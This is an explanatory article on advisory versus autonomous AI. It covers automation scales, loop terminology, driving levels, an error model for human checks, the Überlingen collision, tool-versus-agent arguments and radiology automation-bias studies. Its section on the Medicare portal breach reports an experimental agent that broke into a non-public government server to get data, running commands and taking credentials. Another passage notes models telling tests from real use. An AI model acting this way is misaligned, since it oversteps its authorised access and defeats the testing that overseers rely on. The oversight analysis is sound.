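# Advisory and autonomous AI: why advice is preferred, where autonomy is accepted, and who answers for harm

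## Advice, approval and autonomous action

An advisory artificial intelligence (AI) system makes recommendations, which take effect only if a person acts on them. An AI system acts autonomously when it carries out an action without a person approving that action. Hospitals, car makers, armed forces and their regulators have to choose between advice and autonomy, sometimes for the same software. Their choice affects how accidents happen, who could have prevented them and who pays.

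Many working systems fall between advice and autonomous action. A car may steer itself while the driver watches the road. A hospital program may place an order that goes through unless a doctor cancels it. Engineers working on remote-controlled undersea vehicles were grading such arrangements in the 1970s, and their vocabulary has since spread to aviation, medicine and driving.

### Four questions

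Calling a machine "automated" does not specify whether the machine or a person gathers the information, chooses what to do, carries out the choice, or can stop it. These roles can be divided between them. A navigation app, for example, gathers traffic reports and chooses a route, but the driver turns the wheel and can ignore the app at any junction.

*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) describes a more unusual mix of human and machine control, in a ground-collision system that entered the US F-16 fighter fleet in 2014. The pilot chooses where to fly and controls the aircraft for almost the whole flight, but the software can override the pilot. It tracks the aircraft's position relative to the ground and, if a crash is about to happen, takes the controls, rolls the wings level and pulls up hard. To avoid interfering with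 the mission, it waits until after the point at which a human pilot would have reacted. Hobbs and Li credit it with saving 13 pilots. The system contains no machine learning, so the four questions apply to conventional software as well as to AI.

### Scales of automation

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how a person might share work with a computer when operating a distant vehicle through its cameras and mechanical arms. In a related system at the same laboratory, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, an operator could teach a mechanical arm to unscrew a nut, press a button to make it repeat the job, and take control back by pulling on the control stick. Was that arm automated? The popular view at the time allowed only a yes or a no. According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, a later book on the field, Sheridan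 and Verplank proposed their levels of automation to counter that view. There are ten, and in the wording now usual they run roughly as follows:

1. The computer gives no help, and the person does everything.
2. The computer sets out all the options.
3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
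7. It acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person.
10. It decides everything and acts, ignoring the person.

A person who does nothing prevents the action at the fifth level but permits it at the sixth. From the seventh level upward, the levels differ mainly in what the person finds out and when.

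The list does not cover who gathered the information. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four classes of function: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. Each class can have its own level of automation, so a system gets four ratings instead of one. A weather radar that leaves all routing to the pilot would rate high on acquisition and near zero on decision. The model has no separate class for the power to stop an action, which appears only in the levels.

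The two scales also had different purposes. Sheridan and Verplank never meant their 1978 levels to guide designers, though critics complained that the levels failed to do so. Parasuraman and his co-authors meant their model to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far, and they warned that automation changes people's work as well as reducing it.

### One hospital program, four arrangements

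Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Suppose a hospital program reads every patient's vital signs and laboratory results, estimates who may have sepsis, and works out an antibiotic dose. For one patient the dose is wrong because her kidneys have begun to fail since her last blood test, and a dose meant for healthy kidneys will build up in her blood. Her record does not yet show the kidney failure, but a doctor at the bedside could discover it, for instance by noticing that she has hardly passed any urine.

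In the most limited arrangement, the program gathers and analyses information and displays only a risk score. The doctor examines the patient, chooses the drug, calculates the dose and writes the order. The program suggests no dose for her to check, so avoiding a wrong dose depends on her own calculation, as it would without the program. The score can still mislead her about whether to treat the patient at all.

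If the program recommends an antibiotic and a dose, a doctor's job changes from working out an answer to judging one. She must notice if the recommendation does not suit the patient, and change or refuse it before she signs. She may have to write the order herself, or the program may fill it in and wait for a single click. These arrangements look similar, but a five-step scale by Endsley and Kiris (1995), summarised by the American research organisation MITRE, distinguishes them. In "decision support", the system suggests while the human decides and acts. In "consensual AI", the system decides and acts once the human agrees. In both cases, if another emergency calls the doctor away before she acts, the patient is spared a wrong dose but also gets no antibiotic, which is itself dangerous in sepsis.

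If a program places an order unless a doctor objects within, say, fifteen minutes, the doctor's absence lets the order through, whereas it would block an order that needed her approval. Endsley and Kiris call this level of automation "monitored AI". To stop a wrong order, the doctor must see the notice, recognise the error and object before the time runs out.

If a program orders drugs directly, the doctor has nothing to approve and no period in which to veto. She can prevent a wrong dose only by learning of the order some other way and cancelling it before anyone gives the drug, or by having set limits in advance, such as a rule that the program may not order for patients whose last kidney test is more than a day old. After the program places an order, a pharmacist may check it and a nurse may hang the drip, and either might stop it. A program that acts without the doctor's approval may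 therefore still depend on several other people to carry out its choice.

### In the loop and on the loop

Engineers often describe the same differences by where the person stands relative to a "loop", the repeated cycle in which a system observes, decides and acts. With a human in the loop, nothing happens until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person watches and can intervene. Hobbs and Li add a third category, human out of the loop, in which the system acts on its own, perhaps after some initial guidance. The doctor who reads a score or signs a recommended order is in the loop, the one with fifteen minutes to object is on it, and the one whose program places orders on its own is out of it.

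Hobbs and Li match each arrangement to a kind of task. Approval suits separate decisions with long gaps between them, such as planning a spacecraft's path. Supervision suits work where human decisions may be too slow and not every act needs consent. A system may have to run without a human where regular communication is impossible. In their description, a human in the loop must know the state of the system and have time to evaluate the proposed act, as well as being able to approve it. A doctor who signs forty pre-filled orders in two minutes does not meet that standard.

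"Human in the loop" has a second meaning, which causes confusion. Machine learning researchers often use it when people label data or correct a model that otherwise runs by itself. Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, give the example of a video recommender, where users can send corrections but the software still picks the videos. They contrast it with a program that assists a physician. When she prescribes oral steroids for a knee injury, the program alerts her that the patient is diabetic, and she either explains that acute pain comes first or changes the prescription. The physician is in control, and treatment would continue without the program. Natarajan and colleagues would call the physician's program "AI in the loop" and keep "human in the loop" for the recommender, which is nearly the reverse of Hobbs and Li's usage.

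The dispute is partly about words, but it also affects how systems are evaluated. Natarajan and colleagues argue that a system that decides on its own can reasonably be judged on its accuracy, whereas one that assists a physician should be judged by what happens to her patients. Hobbs and Li's definition is easier to use for classifying arrangements, because anyone can check whether an act goes ahead without approval.

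### The driving levels

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering society's standard, is the usual reference for describing automation in cars. It sets out six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). A level applies to a feature while it is switched on, and one car may have several features at different levels. Warnings do not count toward any level, and neither does emergency braking, because it acts only briefly and does not change the driver's role.

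Three of the levels matter most in debates about limited autonomy. A traffic jam on a limited-access highway shows the difference between the lower two. Vehicles enter and leave this kind of road only by ramps, and it has no crossings and normally no pedestrians or cyclists.

At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the person is still the driver. *Levels of Automation*, an industry explainer from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, gives the example of a freeway traffic jam assistant that keeps the car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead. The driver must watch the road throughout and be ready to take over at any moment, with or without a warning. The driver is therefore on the loop, supervising the car without approving each movement of the wheel.

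At Level 3 the person is no longer driving, though the traffic, the road and the car's movements may look the same as at lower levels. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (ISO/SAE International, 2021) gives the example of a feature that does all the driving in heavy traffic on fully access-controlled freeways. The person may look away but must resume driving when the system issues a takeover request. If the person doesn't respond, the car may take a last-resort measure such as stopping in its lane. The sepsis program has no exact equivalent, but the closest would be a version that orders antibiotics by itself and pages a doctor whenever a case exceeds its abilities.

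Level 4 removes the need for that person. The example in the joint standard is a feature that drives within a mapped boundary in a city centre and deals with its own failures, if necessary by bringing the car to a safe stop. A Level 4 car may still ask someone to drive. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language gloss on the SAE standard, explains that you may have to drive to maintain safety at Level 3, but only to reach your destination at Level 4, so a passenger who sleeps through a Level 4 request will be late or fail to reach the destination.

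### The operational design domain

Each of those examples was limited to a particular place, either a freeway in heavy traffic or a city centre inside a boundary. An automated system's operational design domain is the set of stated conditions in which it is designed to work, which can include road type, speed, weather, time of day and geography. Engineers use the term for ships, trains and farm robots as well as cars. Its use assumes that every automated system has limits and that its maker should state them.

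A driving feature's level describes how much the person can leave to the car, and its domain describes where the feature can work. A higher level does not imply a wider domain. A Level 4 feature may work only at low speed on one closed campus, while a Level 2 feature may work on most roads in a country. *Driving Automation Definitions* treats level and domain together as a promise from the developer to the public about what the feature can do. That promise needs evidence, and stating a domain does not by itself prove that the system is safe there.

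The same idea applies in a hospital. The sepsis program's domain might be adults on general wards with a kidney test from the past day, which would exclude children, patients on dialysis and the woman whose kidneys had begun to fail. A person or software then has to detect when a patient falls outside that domain. In driving, a Level 3 car has to detect that it is about to leave its domain and alert the driver in time, whereas at Level 2 the driver has to recognize when the car is about to leave it.

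### Labels and roles

All these terms describe how people and machines are supposed to divide the work. SAE International states explicitly that a driver who neglects the road while cruise control manages the speed still has the role of driver. This rule is sensible because a standard has to classify a feature before anyone has used it, but it also means that the classification is not evidence of what drivers actually do.

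Advice can work as a decision when doctors rarely refuse it. Suppose a hospital's sepsis program recommends 1,000 doses, 30 of them wrong, and doctors accept 990. Even if all ten refused doses were wrong, 20 wrong doses still reach patients, compared with 30 if the program had ordered treatment itself. The hospital may call the program advisory, and a doctor signs every order, but for most of the patients at risk from a wrong dose, the recommendation worked as a decision. Doctors may accept so many recommendations because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what it fails to flag. The hospital's own rules may also contribute. If refusing requires a written justification and accepting requires one click, doctors will refuse less often whatever they think of the dose.

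A high acceptance rate does not prove that doctors check carelessly. If the program had made only ten errors in the 1,000 recommendations, doctors who caught every error would also have accepted 990. To tell these cases apart, a hospital needs to know which recommendations its doctors refused and whether those were the wrong ones. A program labelled autonomous can also become advisory in practice, if staff distrust it and cancel enough of the orders it places.

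## Why a person is placed between the recommendation and the act

A hospital that makes a doctor approve every order a program recommends pays for the doctor's time and loses some of the speed that made the program attractive. Institutions accept the expense and delay for four main reasons.

The most familiar reason is that a person gives a second chance to catch errors. If the program calculates the wrong dose, a doctor may notice before a nurse gives the drug. The doctor may also know things the program does not, as with the sepsis patient whose kidney failure was not yet in her record. Someone who checked her dose against that record alone would probably have agreed with the program.

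Requiring approval also gives a person the chance to stop an act that can't be undone, such as giving a patient a drug. For acts that can be reversed, such as booking an appointment, reviewing a sample afterwards may work nearly as well as approving each one beforehand, and it takes less work. A hospital could sensibly let a program book appointments on its own and still require a signature when the same program recommends antibiotics.

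Finally, requiring a doctor's approval makes an identifiable person responsible for the decision. The patient's family can ask her for reasons and colleagues can correct her, although her signature does not settle who is legally responsible. This is a reason to require approval even if she never catches an error. It is also the easiest purpose to meet only on paper, because a doctor with no time to examine the patient can still sign the order.

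### When checking reduces errors

A second look seems bound to help, but a short calculation shows that it can also add errors. Suppose a machine gives wrong advice with probability *e*. A person catches wrong advice with probability *c*, and wrongly overrides right advice with probability *f*. An error can then get through in two ways. Either the machine is wrong and the person misses it, which happens with probability *e*(1 − *c*), or the machine is right and the person overrides it, which happens with probability (1 − *e*)*f*. Together:

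final error rate = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

If the machine acted alone, its error rate would be *e*. A person who checks its recommendations corrects a share *c* of the errors but turns a share *f* of the correct recommendations into errors. The check therefore lowers the error rate only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*.

The table shows what happens in 1,000 cases as the machine improves, assuming a person catches 60% of its wrong advice and overrides 2% of its right advice.

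| Machine's error rate | Errors if it acts alone | Errors the person catches | Errors the person adds | Errors after the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 60 | 18 | 58 |
| 5% | 50 | 30 | 19 | 39 |
| 3.2% | 32 | 19 | 19 | 32 |
| 1% | 10 | 6 | 20 | 24 |

Suppose a human reviewer corrects 60% of a machine's wrong recommendations (*c*) but also wrongly changes 2% of its correct ones (*f*). If the machine errs 5% of the time, the review lowers the error rate to 3.9%. If the machine errs 1% of the time, the same review raises the error rate to about 2.4%. The review has no net effect when the machine's error rate, *e*, satisfies *e*/(1 − *e*) = *f*/*c* = 1/30, which puts *e* at about 3.2%.

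The person in the table is equally good at the job in every row. A hospital with a check that works well could therefore buy a better version of the program and end up with more errors than if it had removed the check, even if its doctors were as careful as before. Greater vigilance would not necessarily solve the problem. At a machine error rate of 1%, even a doctor who caught every wrong recommendation would leave an error rate of almost 2%, all of it from overriding good advice. If she still caught 60% of the machine's errors, the check would reduce errors overall only if she overrode fewer than about 6 in every 1,000 right recommendations.

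These results depend on the strong assumptions that each piece of advice is either right or wrong and that a person who catches an error always replaces it with the right answer. The model also counts every override of right advice as an error. That is often too harsh, since a doctor who rejects one suitable antibiotic may choose another that works just as well. For a fairer estimate, *f* should include only the overrides that end badly.

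The model also holds *c* and *f* fixed while *e* changes. In practice, people who rarely see errors may stop looking for them, and the share of errors people catch varies widely between studies. *c* and *f* can also change independently. If a doctor overrides the program only when she has found something at the bedside that the record lacks, she may catch few errors but add almost none, so her check would help even with a very accurate program. The case for requiring a person's approval is therefore stronger when that person knows something the system doesn't than when they only offer a second opinion on the same data.

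The formula compares the program with and without a human check. A hospital deciding whether to buy the program also needs to know how often its doctors err without it.

### When one mistake costs more than the other

Counting errors treats them all as equally bad, which they seldom are. Suppose a bank's program recommends which payments to release. Releasing a fraudulent payment may lose the whole sum, while holding a genuine one causes a delay and a phone call. If *M* is the harm from a machine error that gets through and *O* is the harm from overriding good advice, the check is worthwhile when *ecM* is greater than (1 − *e*)*fO*.

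Suppose a missed error costs ten times as much as a wrong override. With a machine that errs 1% of the time, 1,000 unchecked cases cost the equivalent of 100 wrong overrides. With the check, the four missed errors cost 40 and the 20 wrong overrides cost 20, for a total of 60. The check raises the number of errors from 10 to 24 but cuts the loss by 40%. The break-even error rate falls from 3.2% to about 0.3%, so the bank would have reason to keep its checkers until the program erred less often than that.

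A wrong override can also do more harm than a missed error. If it does twice as much, the check does more harm than good even with a machine that errs 5% of the time. The number of errors still falls from 50 to 39, but the total harm rises from 50 to 58, counting each missed error as 1. This is most likely in an emergency, when rejecting a correct warning can be fatal. The formula also leaves out the time the person spends deciding, which matters in an emergency.

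### The Überlingen collision

Airliners carry a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which works independently of air traffic control. When another aircraft comes too close, TCAS first issues a traffic advisory, so that the crew can prepare, and then a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. If both aircraft have TCAS, their units coordinate so that one crew receives "climb" and the other "descend". TCAS is an advisory system because the pilots fly the manoeuvre themselves, but they have only seconds to decide.

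On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft flying from Bergamo to Brussels converged at about 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. A centre in Zurich was controlling both aircraft. Investigators at the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation bureau, reconstructed the last minute from flight recorders, radio recordings and radar data in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

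Fifty seconds before the collision, both crews received a traffic advisory. Seven seconds later the controller began telling the Tupolev crew to descend quickly because of crossing traffic. As he finished, TCAS issued a resolution advisory to each aircraft, telling the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's pilots were already beginning to descend. A copilot seated behind them, who had no official role on the flight, pointed out that the advisory was "climb". The pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller repeated his order and the crew acknowledged it. The Boeing's captain followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. Eight seconds before the impact, TCAS issued an "increase climb" advisory to the Tupolev, and the copilot spoke up again. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

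The controller noticed the conflict late, which the BFU attributed largely to his working conditions. His colleague was resting, a night-time practice that management had tolerated for years, and he was covering two workstations while trying to hand over a delayed Airbus. Maintenance work had removed the visual conflict alert from his screen and cut his direct telephone lines. A controller in Karlsruhe saw an alert about two minutes before the collision and tried to warn Zurich, but could not get through.

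According to the BFU, the controller's order for the Tupolev to descend came too late to keep the required distance between the aircraft, but it would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The controller could not know that TCAS had instructed the Boeing to descend as well. He missed the Boeing crew's radio report of its descent because another transmission overlapped it. He also told the Tupolev crew that the Boeing was to their right, when it was to their left.

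The simple error model cannot represent this accident, because it treats advice as right or wrong on its own. Whether the Tupolev should have descended depended on what the Boeing was doing at that moment. The person giving the competing instruction also knew less than the machine about the most important fact, the reverse of the sepsis example. It would be unfair to call the Tupolev crew simply careless, because they had about half a minute, two conflicting instructions, and an operations manual whose wording gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions.

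### The rule on collision advisories

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, had already tried to settle which instruction pilots should follow. Its 1997 training objectives were for pilots to follow the resolution advisory if a controller's instruction conflicted with it, and ICAO (2002) reminded governments of this by letter after the accident. But the objectives were guidance on training, and BFU found that the rules and manuals as a whole were incomplete and partly contradictory. In October 2002, BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to obey the advisory whatever the controller said.

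Überlingen was the second such case in eighteen months. In January 2001 two wide-bodied aircraft nearly collided over Japan, injuring passengers and crew, after a controller's instruction conflicted with an advisory and a crew manoeuvred against it. ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003), which uses the general name for systems such as TCAS, gave two reasons for ranking the advisory above the controller's instruction. Controllers may not know that an advisory exists, and the other aircraft may be carrying out the matching half of the manoeuvre.

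The amended procedure (ICAO, 2003) requires pilots to follow a resolution advisory (RA) immediately unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must follow it even if a controller tells them otherwise, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Warnings of a stall, wind shear or approaching ground still take precedence. Pilots must not rely on what they see instead, because the aircraft in view may not be the one that triggered the advisory. The US regulator, the FAA, later shortened the rule to "Fly the RA" in its notice *Responding to a TCAS resolution advisory (RA)*, which cites Überlingen.

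The British version of the rule, CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, also requires controllers to give way. Once a pilot has reported an advisory, the controller may not try to change the aircraft's path and is no longer responsible for keeping it apart from others affected by the manoeuvre. The controller takes that responsibility back only after the crew reports that it has resumed, or is resuming, its cleared route.

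A pilot therefore still stands between the advisory and the act, but with very little discretion. In a passage quoted by the aviation news outlet FlightGlobal, BFU called TCAS "semi-automatic" because its design allows only one response to a resolution advisory, which is to follow it. Regulators tried to bring the error model's *f* as close to zero as they could, and accepted that pilots would then catch fewer wrong advisories, apart from those that would plainly endanger the aircraft. That is sensible when advice is reliable, time is short and the two crews must coordinate. It doesn't justify telling a doctor to follow every recommended dose, since she usually has minutes to spare and can examine the patient.

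### Tools and agents

TCAS does one narrow job. People have argued for more than a decade about whether AI systems that can do many kinds of work should be built to act at all.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an early case for advisory AI in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), a critique of a research institute that studied the dangers of highly intelligent machines. He argued that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. Both calculate which action would best achieve some aim, given the available data. A tool then displays that action, along with its likely consequences and the alternatives, whereas an agent carries it out. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which works out a route that the driver is free to ignore. He thought even very powerful AI might work this way, so that people could inspect a plan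 before it was carried out.

Keeping AI advisory has all the advantages of requiring human approval, but also its limits. A driver can judge a suggested route at a glance, but someone reviewing a plan that has thousands of steps, or that depends on reasoning she cannot follow, may catch few of its errors however long she studies it. An advisory tool is also easy to turn into an agent, because a programmer can pass its output straight to software that carries it out.

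The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that competition would push people to let AI systems act without approval. A person who must approve each step slows a system down, and in a business such as high-frequency trading, where rivals act in fractions of a second, a firm that waits for approval loses. Branwen also argued that agents would give better advice than tools, because a system that can choose what data to collect, which experiments to run and where to direct its computing effort will learn more than one that only receives what people give it.

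Gwern's argument persuasively forecasts what an open market rewards. It is less convincing as a claim that limits cannot hold, because competitors have much less to gain from breaking a rule that binds them all. For example, no airline gains by letting its pilots ignore collision advisories. The argument also does not show that agents are safe. If Gwern is right, people will adopt them even where a slower arrangement would cause less harm.

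Two papers renewed the case for limits in 2025. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues (2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. One part would form theories to explain observations, another would use those theories to answer questions, and both would include a measure of uncertainty in their output. The system would have no goals of its own. Bengio and his colleagues also suggested using it as a guardrail that would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if that probability were too high.

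The guardrail partly answers Gwern, because it replaces the person Karnofsky wanted with a machine that can work at an agent's speed. It would still miss some harmful actions and block some harmless ones, so the error model applies to it too. It would also lose one benefit of human approval, which is that an identifiable person decides each case.

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues (2025) were more direct in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They ranked systems by how much control people hand over, from programs whose AI output has no effect on what the software does next to agents that write and run new code on their own. They argued that the risks to people grow with each step and concluded that nobody should build the last kind, but they did not object to agents that leave people some control. One of their examples was a false alarm in 1980, when US computers indicated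 that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People discovered the mistake by comparing separate warning systems. They had information that the faulty system lacked and enough time to use it, whereas the Zurich controller had neither.

Evidence on present systems supports arguments both for and against requiring human approval. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list autonomous operation among the abilities that have improved most, as Gwern's argument would predict. They regard agents as riskier than systems that only respond, because people have less opportunity to intervene before a failure does harm. They also report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a developer could miss a dangerous capability before release. This weakens the main alternative to approving individual acts, which is to test a system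 thoroughly and then let it run. But they also cite early evidence that reliance on AI tools encourages automation bias, which would make human approval a weaker safeguard. The report makes no specific policy recommendations.

### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website without anyone's approval. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) describes this as the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government site. The agent was an experimental model that OpenAI was training and evaluating internally, without the full safeguards of its public products.

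The task was harmless. According to OpenAI's statement, reported in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), the company had asked the model to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria, and expected it to use published statistics. The model had trouble finding the figures and discovered a way into the non-public part of a statistics service for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. There it ran commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records.

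Nobody at OpenAI noticed the Medicare breach for almost two months. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, dates the break-in to the early morning of 19 June. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, during a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September, the company emailed the responsible agency at an address meant for tips from the public, where staff first saw the message the next day. OpenAI said in the email that it had found no evidence of access to credentials, but its later public statement contradicted this. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for its handling of the response.

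A person who had to approve each command would have had a good chance of stopping the agent, because making a government server carry out instructions sent through a public reporting page has no place in a search for published statistics. But no company could have people approve every step in billions of runs, and reviewers who had clicked through thousands of routine web requests might well have approved this one too. A more practical rule would require approval only for certain acts, such as running commands on someone else's server. Software would then have to recognise those acts reliably, including ones its designers had not foreseen.

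OpenAI chose mainly to restrict what its agents could reach. Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that the company blocked live internet access in these research environments and now gives agents stored copies of web pages instead. The company also says that its current monitoring would have detected the activity and paged staff for urgent review. That alarm puts a person on the loop, but an agent may do damage before anyone responds. Blocking internet access does not depend on a quick human response, though it is practical only for agents that can work offline.

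## How well people check machine advice

A human check is useful only if the person catches enough wrong advice without rejecting too much correct advice. Psychologists first studied this in simulated cockpits. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people's errors in a simulated flight with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended decisions. Aviation Today (2000) reported that 80 student volunteers took part, half with the computer and half with only flight instruments. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the students without it did better.

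The students who had the aid made two kinds of error, both covered by the term "automation bias". They made errors of omission, missing events that the aid did not report even though their instruments showed those events. They also made errors of commission, following the aid's recommendations when accurate instruments contradicted its advice.

*Automation*, a report on a related experiment, compared how people responded to identical events with and without a decision aid. People with the aid missed more of the events it failed to report but did modestly better on all the others. Whether such an aid reduces errors overall therefore depends on how often it fails.

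Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also found that two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss events the machine didn't report and to follow its wrong directives. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong directives, but no less likely to miss unreported events. One likely reason is that a wrong recommendation gives people something to question. If a hospital's sepsis program recommends too high a dose, a doctor may question it, but nothing prompts her to check a patient with sepsis whom the program fails to flag.

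### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Radiologists make good subjects for such experiments because researchers can show many of them the same image and often know the right answer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

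| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists graded fewer than half of the images correctly when the suggestion was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, cautions against applying these figures directly to practice, partly because the researchers simulated the AI. Every image came with a suggestion, so the gap between the two columns combines the help from good suggestions with the harm from bad ones.

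*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested ten readers from the British National Health Service's breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms unaided, then read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious regions. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The median share of these cancers that readers detected fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it.

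Eye tracking showed that the readers fixed their gaze slightly less often on the cancers the AI had missed, 0.44 times a second with AI compared with 0.47 without it. That change was small compared with the fall in sensitivity, so some readers may have looked at a cancer and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it.

The AI's false alarms did not mislead these readers in the same way. On 14 mammograms that the AI had wrongly flagged, they correctly gave the all-clear more often with the AI (39%) than without it (21%). *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a false positive when working alone. Only two did so with the AI, although it displayed three prompts. The prompts' low scores, 10% and 35%, may have reassured the readers.

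Less experienced readers appear to be more vulnerable to false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. For scans the AI had wrongly flagged, inexperienced readers gave the lowest rating of suspicion in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers gave that rating in 19 of 30 both times. Together with the British result, this suggests that experience protects people better against a false flag than against a missing one, though both groups of readers were small.

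Both mammogram experiments contained far more wrong advice than a hospital should expect. In the British one, the AI was wrong on 28 of 60 cases. The experiments therefore show how people respond to wrong advice, but not how many patients would be harmed in routine use. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) found that radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI support. They also spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, which saves time when the AI marks the right place but may lead them to miss a cancer when it doesn't.

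### Advice that radiologists underuse

People can also give a machine's advice too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 professional radiologists to diagnose chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. The radiologists always saw the X-ray and, depending on the experimental condition, an AI's estimated probabilities of disease, the patient's clinical history, both or neither.

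The AI's predictions were more accurate than those of 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing them did not improve the radiologists' diagnoses on average. The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's predictions, but they did better with its help only when it was highly confident, and did worse when it was uncertain. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, improved their diagnoses.

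To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reasoner who combines evidence by the rules of probability. In simplified form, their model is:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(odds from the radiologist's own evidence)

The ideal reasoner sets *b* and *d* to 1, and counts only what the AI's prediction adds to her own evidence. If *b* is smaller than *d*, the person gives the AI too little weight relative to her own judgement, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect. They use "automation bias" more narrowly than most writers, to mean that *b* is larger than *d*. The radiologists showed automation neglect, and they also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

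An invented example shows how someone can make both mistakes at once. A radiologist puts the odds of pneumonia at 3 to 1, or 75%. The AI then gives a prediction that is four times as likely when pneumonia is present as when it is absent. If that evidence were independent of hers, she should multiply her odds by four, to 12 to 1, or 92%. But suppose the AI is responding to the same shadow she has already seen. Its prediction then adds nothing, and she should stay at 75%. If she gives the AI half weight (*b* = 0.5), she multiplies her odds by two, the square root of four, and reaches 6 to 1, or 86%. Half weight would be too little if the AI's evidence were independent, but here it makes her too confident because she has counted the same shadow twice.

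Because of these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most patients would be best served by either the AI alone or a radiologist alone, and few by a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. The result depends on their standard for a correct diagnosis, which was the average opinion of five specialists because many chest conditions have no definitive test. Those specialists had also read the clinical history, which may account for part of the history's apparent value.

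The same person can rely too much on machine advice in some cases and too little in others. A radiologist may defer to the AI when it is wrong and overrule it when it is right. In both situations she lacks a way to tell whether the AI is right, and a general instruction to trust it more, or less, would not give her one.

### Combinations compared with people and machines alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, giving 370 comparisons in all. To put different tasks on one scale, the meta-analysis used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the scores' standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

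People working with AI did considerably better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.23). The losses came in tasks where people chose among fixed options, which made up about 85% of the comparisons. When people created something, such as a text or an image, working with AI produced slightly better results than either alone, though that gain could be due to chance.

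People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments on different tasks that used the same layout and an AI that was 73% accurate in each. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, which is worse than the AI alone. At classifying birds, people were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI.

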